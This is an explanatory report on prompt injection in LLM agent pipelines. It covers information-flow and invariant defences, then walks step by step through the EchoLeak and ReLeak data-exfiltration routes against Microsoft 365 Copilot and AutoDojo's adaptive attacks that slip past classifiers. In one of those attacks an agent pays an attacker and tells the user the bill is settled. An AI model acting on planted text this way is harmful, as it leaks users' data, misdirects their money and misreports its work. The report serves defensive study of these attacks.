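# Security in Language-Model Pipelines: Filtering Inputs and Preserving Invariants

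## What a language-model pipeline is and what securing it means

A language-model pipeline is a system in which several language-model components and tools pass data to one another. A language model alone takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an assistant that books travel, sorts email or pays invoices by connecting it to functions that act on the world, and often by dividing the work among several models. Securing such a system means controlling what those functions do, such as where money goes, who receives a document and which records are deleted. This is hard because the models read text from strangers, and that text can change what the models do next.

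Developers can inspect incoming text and block whatever looks like an attack, which depends on recognising bad text. Or they can decide who may authorise what, state this as a property that must hold at every step of every run, and have ordinary program code enforce it whatever the text contains.

### One request and the parts it passes through

Suppose the user of an office assistant types "pay the bill in this file" and attaches a PDF from a supplier. The harness, the ordinary program around the model, handles the request first. It builds the model's context (the text the model receives on a given call), runs its tool calls and stores its history. Here it joins the user's sentence to the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. A model router picks which of several models will answer, perhaps a cheap one for a lookup and a stronger one for a payment. The planner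 then sets the steps: read the file, find the amount and the payee, check the balance, pay.

In a system with several agents, each a model with its own instructions and tools, an orchestrator selects which agent runs next. It passes the PDF to a summariser, which returns a few lines with the supplier's name, the total and an account number. The planner reads those lines and issues a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. Here the function makes a payment and has fields for recipient and amount. The harness runs the function and adds the result to the context.

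*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of this process as a loop. The agent receives its prompts, may retrieve documents from a database or reason about the next step, and generates a tool call. The environment runs the call, and the result goes into the agent's memory before the loop begins again. All tool results therefore end up in the same text as the system prompt and the user's request. The paper classes both of these as trusted and tool results as untrusted. It puts retrieval databases and training data in between, because most published work trusts them although some attacks arrive through them.

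In the bill example, an outsider's text enters through the PDF, written by the supplier or someone posing as the supplier. The planner never opens the PDF, but it reads a summary that the PDF's author could influence, and the orchestrator may choose the next agent based on that summary. If the conversation grows long, the harness may replace it with a model-written summary so that the agent can continue (context compaction). Claims from the PDF can then survive in what looks like the system's own history. For this reason, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) counts the earlier outputs of other agents and any stored memory as untrusted, alongside web pages, files and email.

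### Instructions and data in one channel

In indirect prompt injection, someone plants text in data that a model reads, and the model obeys or relies on that text against the user's wishes. (In direct injection, the attacker types into the system as its user.) *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting tool whose developer instructs a model to score each CV against a job description. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply even though the candidate never had access to the tool.

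Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, and the comparison is useful mainly for showing how the two differ. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose a website looks up invoices by customer name, and its program carelessly pastes whatever the visitor typed into the middle of a query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then change the query itself. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first sends the database a query with a gap in it, such as `SELECT total FROM invoices WHERE customer = ?`. The database parses the query, using the grammar of SQL to work out which words are commands and where a value belongs. The program supplies the name only after the query's structure is fixed, so the database can treat the name only as a string to compare, whatever characters it contains.

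Other vulnerabilities have the same history. In a buffer overflow, an attacker's data overwrites memory that controls the program; in cross-site scripting, a visitor's input becomes part of a web page's code. Narisetty and colleagues conclude from these cases that "detection lost and structure won", meaning that engineers contained the attacks by separating data from commands rather than by getting better at recognizing malicious input.

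English grammar doesn't mark which sentences are commands to the machine and which are content. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The harness can put separators around the supplier's text, but these are more tokens in the same sequence, and nothing forces the model to treat the text between them as data, the way a database treats a value that fills a placeholder in a query. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that current models do not keep a usable separation between instructions and data, and that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably creates one.

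David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and instead compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", so the sensible course is to limit the damage that confusion can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

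### Filters and invariants

A filter is a classifier, rule or model that inspects text and blocks or cleans what looks like an attack. It can scan the PDF before it reaches the summariser, or the summariser's output before it reaches the planner. Filters are easy to add to an existing product, and nobody has to decide in advance what the assistant may do. Their weakness is that their decisions depend on how the text is worded. David C warns especially against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Narisetty and colleagues point out that if the filter is itself a language model, an attacker can inject instructions into it too.

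A fraudulent bill is harder to catch because it need not contain any instruction. It may be an ordinary bill with the wrong account number, which a filter that searches for attack-like language would miss.

An invariant is a property that must hold at every step of every run, whatever text the components receive. For example, untrusted data may not determine the recipient of a payment. A program can enforce this invariant by checking where the recipient field came from and blocking the payment if it came from the PDF. This check doesn't depend on whether the PDF is trustworthy, so it stops the hidden command and the plain wrong number in the same way.

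The legitimate payment fails as well, because the user asked the assistant to pay the bill in the file, and the payee's account number is in that file. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks, meaning tasks in which the user has authorised the agent to base its actions on what it finds. They argue that defences and benchmarks have largely overlooked these tasks. One solution is endorsement, a deliberate, recorded decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. The assistant could show the user the name and account number and pay after the user confirms them. This puts a person back into the process, and the confirmation offers little protection if that person doesn't check the details carefully.

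An invariant also covers only what it states. If the rule restricts the recipient but not the amount, a genuine supplier can still inflate the total. Rules about actions do not protect a user who believes a misleading summary. Narisetty and colleagues distinguish failures of authorisation, where an agent does something harmful, from failures of content, where a chatbot says something harmful. Invariants on tool calls address the former. They accept that filters are useful as one layer among several and hold some fixed attacks to low success rates, but object that filters provide no guarantee, especially against attackers who adapt to the defence.

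### Labels and the rule for combining them

To enforce the rule about recipients, the system has to track where data came from as it passes from the file to the summary and then to the payment. It does this with labels, which are tags that record how far a piece of data is trusted (integrity) or who may read it (confidentiality). Information-flow control consists of attaching labels to data, carrying them over to everything derived from it, and checking them before an action.

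The mathematics dates from 1976. Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave every stored object a security class and wrote A → B when information of class A may flow into class B. An operation ⊕ gives the class of anything computed from two inputs. If a program computes a value from objects a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b, the flow is secure only if

class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

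Denning showed that ⊕ must be a least upper bound, the lowest class into which both inputs may flow. For example, a document that draws on medical and financial records belongs to the class "medical and financial" and may go only where both kinds are allowed. The classes then form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two members have exactly one lowest class above them both and exactly one highest class below them both. Because the flow relation is also transitive, a sequence of steps is secure whenever each step is. A pipeline can therefore be secured by checking every hand-off, without analysing all possible routes through the system.

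Denning's examples concern secrecy. Biba applied similar reasoning to trust in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a study for the US Air Force, where the worry is that bad information will corrupt good. Each subject s (an active program) and each object o (a file or other store) has an integrity level. Under the "low-water mark" policy, a subject that reads an object drops to the lower of the two levels,

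level(s) after reading = min(level(s), level(o)),

and it may modify only objects at or below its own current level. Biba proved that if information can pass from one object to another through any chain of subjects, the last object's level is no higher than the first's. The argument is short. Every subject in the chain has sunk at least to the level of what it read, and it can write only at that level or below, so the level never rises along the way. However many models rewrite the supplier's text, rewriting does not make it trustworthy.

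The bill example uses two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted, and two confidentiality labels, public and confidential. The summariser reads the request and the bill, then looks up the account balance to report whether there is enough money to pay the bill.

| Data | Source | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | the user | trusted | public |
| Bill | the supplier | untrusted | public |
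| Account balance | the bank | trusted | confidential |
| Summary | request, bill and balance | untrusted | confidential |
| Recipient field in the payment call | the summary | untrusted | confidential |

The summary takes the more restrictive label in each column, so it is untrusted because of the bill and confidential because of the balance. When the planner copies the account number into the payment call, the number keeps its label, and a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the call. A policy on outgoing email would stop the planner from sending the summary to the supplier, because the summary draws on the balance. If the user confirms the account number, endorsement changes only that field to trusted.

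The table also shows a drawback of the low-water mark, since one untrusted source is enough to lower the integrity level of the whole summary, including the sentence about the balance. MITRE's study acknowledges that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior". A program's powers shrink with each thing it reads, it can lock itself out of objects it needs, and the only recovery is to restart it. The study describes two alternatives. Strict integrity forbids a subject to read anything below its own level, which preserves the subject's powers but puts much of the data out of reach. The ring policy allows all reading and makes each program responsible for checking what it reads. In a pipeline, the ring policy would mean relying on the model to recognize deceptive text, which the labels were supposed to make unnecessary.

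David C quotes a modern version of the low-water mark, apparently reached without reference to the old one, from a discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An agent reading email from random outsiders should then have no more access to tools than a random outsider would.

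### Implicit flows and noninterference

Information can move without being copied. Denning gives the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". Suppose b starts with a nonzero value. Anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the program never executed the assignment. Denning calls this an implicit flow, in contrast to the explicit flow of copying a value. Pipelines have many implicit flows. For example, a planner might pick a payee from the user's saved contacts based on the name on a supplier's bill. The account number comes from a trusted list, but the supplier still chose the recipient. The payment satisfies an invariant that the recipient must be on the list, but violates one that untrusted data may not influence the choice.

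Noninterference expresses the stricter reading as a property of whole runs. Changing data of one class cannot change what is observed at a class it may not flow to. For the bill, imagine two runs with the same request and the same trusted data but different PDFs. If the recipient differs, untrusted data has interfered. Goguen and Meseguer proposed the idea in 1982. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture notes on their paper, stresses that they separate the policy, which defines the security requirements, from the model, which describes what the system does. Verification then shows that the system satisfies the policy. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues explain that the original aim was to keep what low-security users see independent of what high-security users do. They also compared formally verified systems and found that these use different versions of noninterference, often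 with small variations that make it harder to tell what each proof implies. Readers of a noninterference proof therefore need to check which inputs vary and which outputs must stay the same.

A system that pays whichever supplier is named in the file cannot satisfy the strict form of the property, because different bills should produce different payments. Endorsement has to make an exception, which needs as much scrutiny as the rule. Another limit is that Denning's model leaves out flows through covert channels, such as a process's effect on how busy the computer is.

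### The program that checks

Labels and rules take effect only when a program applies them. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force proposed the reference monitor, which compares every access to data or programs with a list of what each user may do. In a pipeline, the corresponding check sits between the planner and the tools. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) sets three requirements for the mechanism that implements a reference monitor. It must be tamperproof, since otherwise an attacker could alter it. It must run on every access, and any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the other requirements itself. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it works.

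Anderson's panel tested Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf, so the check did not always run. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. A language model, with billions of numerical weights, is much less suitable as a monitor. Narisetty and colleagues observe that designers of systems that enforce policy outside the model have mostly concluded that the model should not make the final check, and have used a deterministic program instead.

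Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, adds principles for what such a program should enforce. Least privilege means that each program and user has only the privileges the job requires. The summariser only needs to read one file, so it should have no access to the payment function. Complete mediation again requires that every access be checked. The tutorial advises being suspicious of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check, since permissions may have changed.

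Their principle of fail-safe defaults bears most directly on the choice between filters and invariants. A system should refuse access by default and grant it only with permission. This is because a mistake in a list of permitted actions usually makes the system refuse something legitimate, and a user soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets something through, and in normal use nobody notices. A filter works like a list of forbidden things, while a rule that no payment goes out without a trusted recipient works like a list of permitted actions.

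### The threat model and the measures

Whether a pipeline is secure depends on what the attacker can do. The usual threat model, as Narisetty and colleagues set it out, aims to protect the integrity of consequential actions (payments, messages, deletions) and the confidentiality of whatever the agent can read. The attacker controls the content of at least one untrusted source, knows how the system and its defences work, and can revise the attack in response to them. The attacker does not control the model's weights or the program that enforces the policy. The system prompt and whatever the user types count as trusted. Trusting everything the user types simplifies the model, but if a user pastes a stranger's paragraph into the chat, the system trusts it as the user's own words, and every label computed from it afterwards is wrong. Researchers have attacked integrity far more often than confidentiality.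 Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 attack papers up to October 2025 and found 30 aimed at integrity and four at confidentiality.

Much of the evidence on defences comes from one benchmark, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024). It simulates a bank, a travel agency, an office workspace with email and calendar, and the Slack chat service. The agent acts through tools that change the simulated state, so a transfer alters a balance. The original version had 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the benchmark now has over 900 pairings of a user task with an attacker's task. The attacker's text appears where a stranger's text naturally would, in the body of an email or inside a file, surrounded by realistic content.

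Each test run gives the agent one user task and hides one attacker's task in the data. A fixed program then judges the outcome, so no model has to decide whether the attack worked. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which ran 13 models through all four settings, reports that the program checks the final state of the environment and the record of tool calls for evidence such as whether the money moved or the email went out. The benchmark also gives the agent the attackers' tasks openly, as if a user had requested them, to find out whether it can carry them out at all. Without this check, an agent that simply lacked the ability to complete an attack would appear secure.

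Two numbers summarise the results. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the attacker's goal is carried out. Utility is the share of the user's own tasks that the system completes. Both are needed, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks. *StepGuard* (2026) places a guard model in front of the tools and measures both. It also uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, in which some third-party text contains helpful instructions that the agent should follow. The choice of tasks can make a defence look better than it is, because a system that ignores all outside instructions loses no utility if the user's prompt always contains everything the agent needs. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of context-dependent tasks to remove that advantage, tried eight defences, and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high utility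 and low delay.

The attack success rate is also limited, because it measures only how a system fared against particular attack texts. In AgentDojo's standard set, those texts are static and were written before the defence under test was known. *AgentDojo* itself describes its first attacks as relatively simple. Anderson's panel met the same problem with "tiger teams", the experts whom organisations hired to break into their own computers. A client learned something when a team found flaws, but the panel wrote that if a team had ever found none, the client could have concluded only that the security of the system was unknown.

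## The Microsoft 365 Copilot data leak of 2025

In January 2025 researchers at the startup Aim Security found that an outsider could extract a company's private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The outsider only had to email an employee, who did not have to open the email or click on anything. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public register of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Copilot had protections against injected instructions, outside links and outside images, but the attack bypassed all of them.

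### Dates, severity and harm

Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot functions, then reported the flaw to Microsoft, according to Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025). Microsoft tried a first fix in April, discovered further problems in May and completed the repair that month. Aim held back its findings until 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that this was a very long time for such a repair. He attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to reach the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem.

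Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that both records describe a network attack that requires no privileges or user action.

There is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw against a customer. A copy of Microsoft's advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the flaw as not exploited, and Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected. Itay Ravia, who heads the research group that found the flaw, repeats this assurance in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), but adds that organisations using Copilot were very likely at risk until Microsoft fixed it. The claim that no customers were affected depends mainly on Microsoft's own statements,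 though Microsoft runs the service and is best placed to know.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the main academic case study, calls this the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The product was real, but the known attack was a demonstration by Aim's researchers. Reddy and Gujral worked from public data and did not reproduce the attack, so their account of Copilot's internals largely depends on Aim's.

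### From the email to the answer

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, the system searches for relevant material and adds it to the model's context. It can draw on the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal web pages and Teams chats. Although only people inside the organisation can ask Copilot questions, anyone can email an employee and so add text to the material Copilot searches.

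The first protection was an injection classifier, which Microsoft meant to stop planted instructions from reaching the model. Aim's email passed because it was worded as a request to the employee who would receive it. Ravia considers such an email inherently difficult to detect, though not impossible, and says that good collections of real injections for training classifiers are scarce. Colleagues and customers send requests for information all day. This one was an attack because Copilot, which had access to the company's files, would act on it, and the email's wording gave little sign of that.

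In both technical accounts, Copilot retrieved the email into its context when the employee asked an ordinary question, so the attack required the employee to use Copilot. Goldman instead describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background. In Aim's tests, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on a variety of topics. Neither technical account describes a check at this stage that separated outside mail from internal documents.

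The context now held the outsider's text next to private material. The model followed the instructions in that text, picked out sensitive details and wrote them into a web address in its answer. According to Ravia, anything in the context could leak, including earlier conversation and retrieved files. Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, and seeing the email among them might have alerted the employee. But the model wrote those references too, and the email's text led it to omit the email.

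Copilot's next protection removed links to outside websites from the answer before the employee saw it, so that only safe destinations, such as internal pages, appeared as clickable links. The model writes its answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation for links, images and formatting. Markdown has more than one way of writing a link, and the removal step missed some of them. It also missed some ways of writing images, which are more dangerous because a browser fetches them without waiting for a click. To fetch an image, the browser sends the image's full address to a server, including any data in it.

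The last protection was a content security policy, a website's list of the domains from which the browser may load a page's content. It was meant to guarantee that Copilot's page would load no images from unknown servers. Microsoft's list consisted mostly of its own services, including a Teams preview service that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted only this permitted Microsoft domain, and the Teams service then passed the data on to the attacker's server.

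### Four local checks and one missing property

Copilot's customers needed the system to prevent outside text from causing private data to leak. Each check examined only part of what that property depends on.

| Check | What it examined | What it could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | The incoming text | Which private files would later share a context with it |
| References in the answer | The sources the model named | Whether the model had left one out |
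| Link removal | The notation of the answer | Whether an address in another notation contained private data |
| Content security policy | The domain of each image | What the service at that domain would do with the request |

Each of these was reasonable on its own. A classifier that blocked every email asking for information would make the assistant useless for email. Copilot's page needs images from Microsoft's services, so its allowlist has to include them, and a preview service has to fetch outside pages. Willison (2025), who had already seen similar leaks in a dozen products, calls the general pattern a "lethal trifecta" of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way of sending data out. Each of the three is an ordinary feature, so reviewers who check one component at a time can approve them all.

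The content security policy enforced its rule exactly. It was ordinary program code, so no wording could change how it applied the rule. It listed permitted domains rather than forbidden ones, the kind of default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommend. But the rule covered only which domains the browser could contact, and nobody had stated a rule about what information could leave through them. By Anderson's standard, any program that can get around the check is part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. The policy, which Ravia prints, had about thirty distinct entries, several of them covering every subdomain of a Microsoft service, so the safety of the data depended on the behaviour of everything behind those entries.

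Denning showed that checking every hand-off secures a whole chain, provided that every check uses the same ordering of security classes. Copilot's checks applied unrelated rules to wording, notation and domains, so passing each one did not guarantee that the whole route was secure. With the labels from the bill example, the answer would have been marked untrusted because of the email and confidential because of the files. A monitor could then have blocked any part of it from reaching an outside server, whichever notation or intermediate service the request used.

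Ravia locates the central fault earlier, in what he calls an "LLM scope violation": untrusted instructions make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's high privileges even when a low-privileged user starts it. David C similarly compares language models to a "confused deputy". Gruss told Goldman that the basic design flaw is that agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and that the remedy is either ad hoc controls or a new design that separates them. The diagnosis is plausible, but a scope violation is hard to observe because it happens inside the model, whereas a program can check a request leaving the system. Aim also sells guardrails against scope violations, so it has a commercial interest in presenting them as a new class of threat that existing products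 miss.

The official classification also points to the connection between components. In its record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, Microsoft puts the flaw in a standard category for output whose special elements a program has failed to neutralise before a "downstream component" uses it. This category describes the link and image problem well, but it fits the email less well because an English request has no special characters to neutralise.

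Reddy and Gujral propose separating sources by origin. If Copilot never used mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects, they write, EchoLeak would fail by design. Yet in their matrix of defences, they rate this measure as failing to stop zero-click leaks, and give the top rating there to strict content security policies, controlled image proxies and human approval. They describe the matrix as reporting tests but also state that they ran no experiments, so it is best read as a set of arguments. The separation is also stricter than the missing property requires. An employee may well want Copilot to compare a customer's email with an internal price list, which is harmless as long as the result stays inside the company. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that excluding outside mail could make Copilot ignore relevant information.

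### Microsoft's response and its layered defence

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It thanked Aim and promised more layers of protection. Reddy and Gujral report that later changes strip some kinds of links and images from content arriving from outside, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications.

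The month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) described its general approach in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. It prefers deterministic defences where possible and uses both kinds in layers that prevent injections, detect them and limit the damage.

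Prevention starts with system prompts that tell the model how to treat outside text. Spotlighting makes that text easier to distinguish by surrounding it with random delimiters, inserting a special mark throughout it, or encoding it. The system prompt then tells the model not to obey any instructions in that text. Microsoft classes both measures as probabilistic because they depend on the model following the system prompt.

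Microsoft detects injections with Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages and updated as new ones appear. When it raises an alarm, the application must block the prompt or take some other defensive action. In the article, Microsoft calls deterministic detection of indirect injection an open research problem and says that its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections". In separate guidance, it tells developers to assume that such injections are inevitable. On this account, a classifier is meant to make attacks harder, but it remains unclear how much harder it makes them for an attacker who adapts.

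The burden therefore falls on the third layer, which is supposed to keep a successful injection from doing harm. Microsoft compares it to the protections that operating systems use to stop memory bugs from becoming working exploits. It has three parts:

- **Access controls** let a company keep sensitive files away from Copilot. They would have reduced what EchoLeak could expose, at the price of making Copilot less useful to employees who need those files. Ravia's claim that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack is compatible with this, because Copilot would still have leaked whatever it could read.
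- **Blocking known exits** covers techniques such as loading an image from an outsider's server. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak of this kind, Microsoft blocked the technique and, it says, looked for variants. EchoLeak got out through gaps in just such blocks. Their guarantees held only for the routes that the rules covered.
- **User consent** applies to actions such as sending an email that Copilot has drafted. It works when there is a visible action to approve, but a browser loads an image without asking.

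Microsoft's article mentions FIDES, a system that attaches security labels to data, among the research projects on which it is building its next defences.

The same research group, by then part of Cato Networks, reported three more zero-click routes for stealing data from Copilot on 3 December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented them as a sequel to EchoLeak. All three again began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. In one, the data left through an image that Microsoft's Bing service fetched, much as the Teams service had done in 2025. In another, Copilot saved a document containing a link, which Microsoft's background processing later followed. In the third, the data left through code that Copilot ran in a sandbox that was supposed to have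 no network access. Microsoft's injection protections stopped none of them. Microsoft closed the routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Cato knows of no attacks on real customers.

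## Filters and other defences tested against attackers who adapt

Microsoft expects some injections to get past its classifier. Two groups of researchers have measured how often a persistent attacker gets past published defences of the same kind. Both found that defences which stop nearly every attack in a standard benchmark stop far fewer once the attacker can revise the text and try again. The two groups' figures differ widely, partly because they gave the attacker different powers.

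### How the defences work

The filter that needs the least computation is a trained classifier. PromptGuard (from Meta), PIGuard and ProtectAI's detector are small language models fine-tuned on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. The classifier scores how closely a passage resembles an injection, and the system removes any passage that scores above a threshold the operator sets. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also removes more harmless text.

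DataFilter is a larger fine-tuned model that takes the user's request and a tool's output, and returns the output with any injected instructions removed. Unlike a classifier that scores sentences one at a time, it therefore has some context for judging whether an instruction belongs to the user's task.

Prompt-level defences change how they present text to the model without changing the text itself. Spotlighting, which Microsoft also uses, marks untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and a reminder puts a warning before each tool result.

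Developers can also train the model to rank instructions, so that the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks text from tools. Wallace and colleagues proposed this "instruction hierarchy" in 2024. StruQ and SecAlign are related methods that fine-tune a model on examples containing injections, so that it learns to keep to the user's task. All three are meant to teach the model to separate instructions from data, because a sequence of tokens has no built-in boundary between them. The results so far are discouraging. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests by Jia and colleagues in which existing attacks, without adaptation, scored 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 on two benchmarks against GPT-4o-mini's instruction hierarchy. Attacks that Jia's group optimised against each defence scored about 1.00 against StruQ on one benchmark, and 0.88 and 0.46 against SecAlign on the two.

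### AutoDojo: an attacker who learns only whether it worked

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests ten defences against a fairly ordinary attacker, who can write in one place that the agent will read, such as a hotel review or a bill, and learns only whether the attack succeeded. For example, someone who redirects payments to their own account can see the money arrive without observing the agent. The attacker knows from public literature what kinds of defence exist, but not which one is running, what the user asked for or how the model works inside.

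A separate language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, does the attacker's writing. It starts from known attacks and their scores, proposes a revision, receives the new score and tries again, for six rounds. Because the attacker can't know what a user will request, one text has to work across many requests. Ma and colleagues therefore score a text x by

S(x) = Σ 1[the agent carries out the attacker's task in case c, given x],

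where the sum runs over the user requests c that lead the agent to read the same document, and the bracket counts 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The main experiments used five target models and 389 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task, taken from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings. Ma and colleagues left out the office workspace because the agents completed neither task in about half of its cases, which would have given the attacker little to learn from. The results for GPT-4o-mini are below, in per cent. "Fixed attack" is one of AgentDojo's standard handwritten texts.

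| Defence | How it works | Utility with no attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 |
| Reminder | warns the model | 68.4 | 39.3 | 40.4 |
| Spotlighting | marks untrusted text | 59.6 | 51.7 | 46.8 |
| PromptGuard | classifier | 63.2 | 54.2 | 49.4 |
| PIGuard | classifier | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| ProtectAI | classifier | 47.4 | 7.2 | 15.4 |
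| DataFilter | model that cleans text | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| Progent | restricts tool calls | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| DRIFT | checks actions against a plan | 49.1 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| CaMeL | tracks where data came from | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROPE | tracks where data came from | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

In several rows AutoDojo does worse than the fixed attack because Ma and colleagues counted only newly written texts, and a blunt command often works better than a subtle one against a weak defence. A real attacker could use whichever text worked best, so the higher of the two figures is the better guide, though it is still a lower bound.

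PIGuard's perfect score against the fixed attack is a poor predictor of its performance against other wordings. AutoDojo succeeded about half as often against PIGuard as against the undefended agent, but the benefit was uneven. In banking, PIGuard did not reduce utility, but AutoDojo still succeeded in 56.3% of cases, compared with 67.4% without any defence. In travel, AutoDojo succeeded in only 8.6% of cases, but the share of users' tasks that the agent completed fell from 65% to 25%, because the classifier also removed harmless sentences that the agent needed. DataFilter reduced utility by only about two points overall, but it let through a third of the attacks.

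The last four defences in the table restrict what the agent may do. Progent checks each tool call against permissions derived from the user's request, and CaMeL plans its steps before reading any untrusted data. ROPE blocks a tool call when a sensitive value, such as a recipient, comes from untrusted content. DRIFT plans a sequence of actions and checks each step against it, but it also uses a language model to judge whether a passage conflicts with the user's task. That check is in effect a filter, which may explain why AutoDojo succeeded against DRIFT more than twice as often as the fixed attack on all three of the models that Ma and colleagues treat as their main cases. CaMeL was the most secure overall, with AutoDojo succeeding in at most 1.8% of cases on any model, but it also lost the most utility on four of the five models. ROPE has the best combination of security and utility on GPT-4o-mini,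 though it shares four authors with AutoDojo, so an independent test would be useful.

GPT-4o-mini is an old and easily misled model. On Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, AutoDojo succeeded in only 1.8% of cases. Adding PIGuard reduced that to 0.8% but also reduced utility from 70.2% to 47.4%, which is too large a loss for such a small gain in security. However, a stronger model doesn't always stop the attacks that the filter misses. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard again stopped every fixed attack, but AutoDojo succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

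Ma and colleagues repeated most of the work on AgentDyn, the benchmark in which some outside text contains instructions that the agent ought to follow. With ProtectAI, both models they tested completed 1.7% of users' tasks, down from 46.7% and 36.7%. Progent, which restricts the agent's actions, also lowered completion, to 6.7% and 1.7%.

The results did not depend much on how many rounds of revision the attacker had or which model played the attacker. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, two rounds gave 26.0% and twelve gave 30.8%, while two other models as the attacker reached 24.9% and 26.2%. Ma and colleagues ran each configuration once and report no confidence intervals, so gaps of a few points between defences mean little, but the rise from 0% to 28% is far too large to be noise.

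### How much the user leaves open

AutoDojo's most useful finding may be about users' requests, which Ma and colleagues sorted by how much each one leaves to outside text. In a fully specified request, the user names the action and every detail, such as the new address to put on an account. In a parameter-open request, the user names the action, but the agent must find some details in a document, as with "pay the bill in this file". An action-open request leaves even the action to outside text, as when the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

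The table gives AutoDojo's success rates, in per cent, against the three stronger filters on GPT-4o-mini.

| Request | User tasks | Attack cases | PIGuard | ProtectAI | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 17 | 127 | 17.3 | 3.9 | 20.5 |
| Parameter-open | 36 | 238 | 31.1 | 18.5 | 38.2 |
| Action-open | 4 | 24 | 54.2 | 45.8 | 54.2 |

The action-open rates are high, but they rest on four tasks, and 54.2% is 13 cases out of 24. More of the successful attacks occurred on parameter-open requests. The percentages imply 109 successful attacks against PIGuard, 74 of them on parameter-open requests. AgentDyn has twelve action-open tasks, and the same ordering appeared in two of its three settings. The exception was the setting for everyday chores, where the agent made similar tool calls whatever the user had asked, and so met similar amounts of planted text.

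One of the banking runs shows why the filters fail. The user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and PIGuard screened the file first. The fixed attack addressed the AI assistant directly and told it to send money. PIGuard removed those sentences, leaving the agent nothing to act on. AutoDojo's version read like a normal bill, with the attacker's account number given as the payee's and no instructions to the assistant. PIGuard removed nothing, and the agent paid the attacker and told the user the bill was settled.

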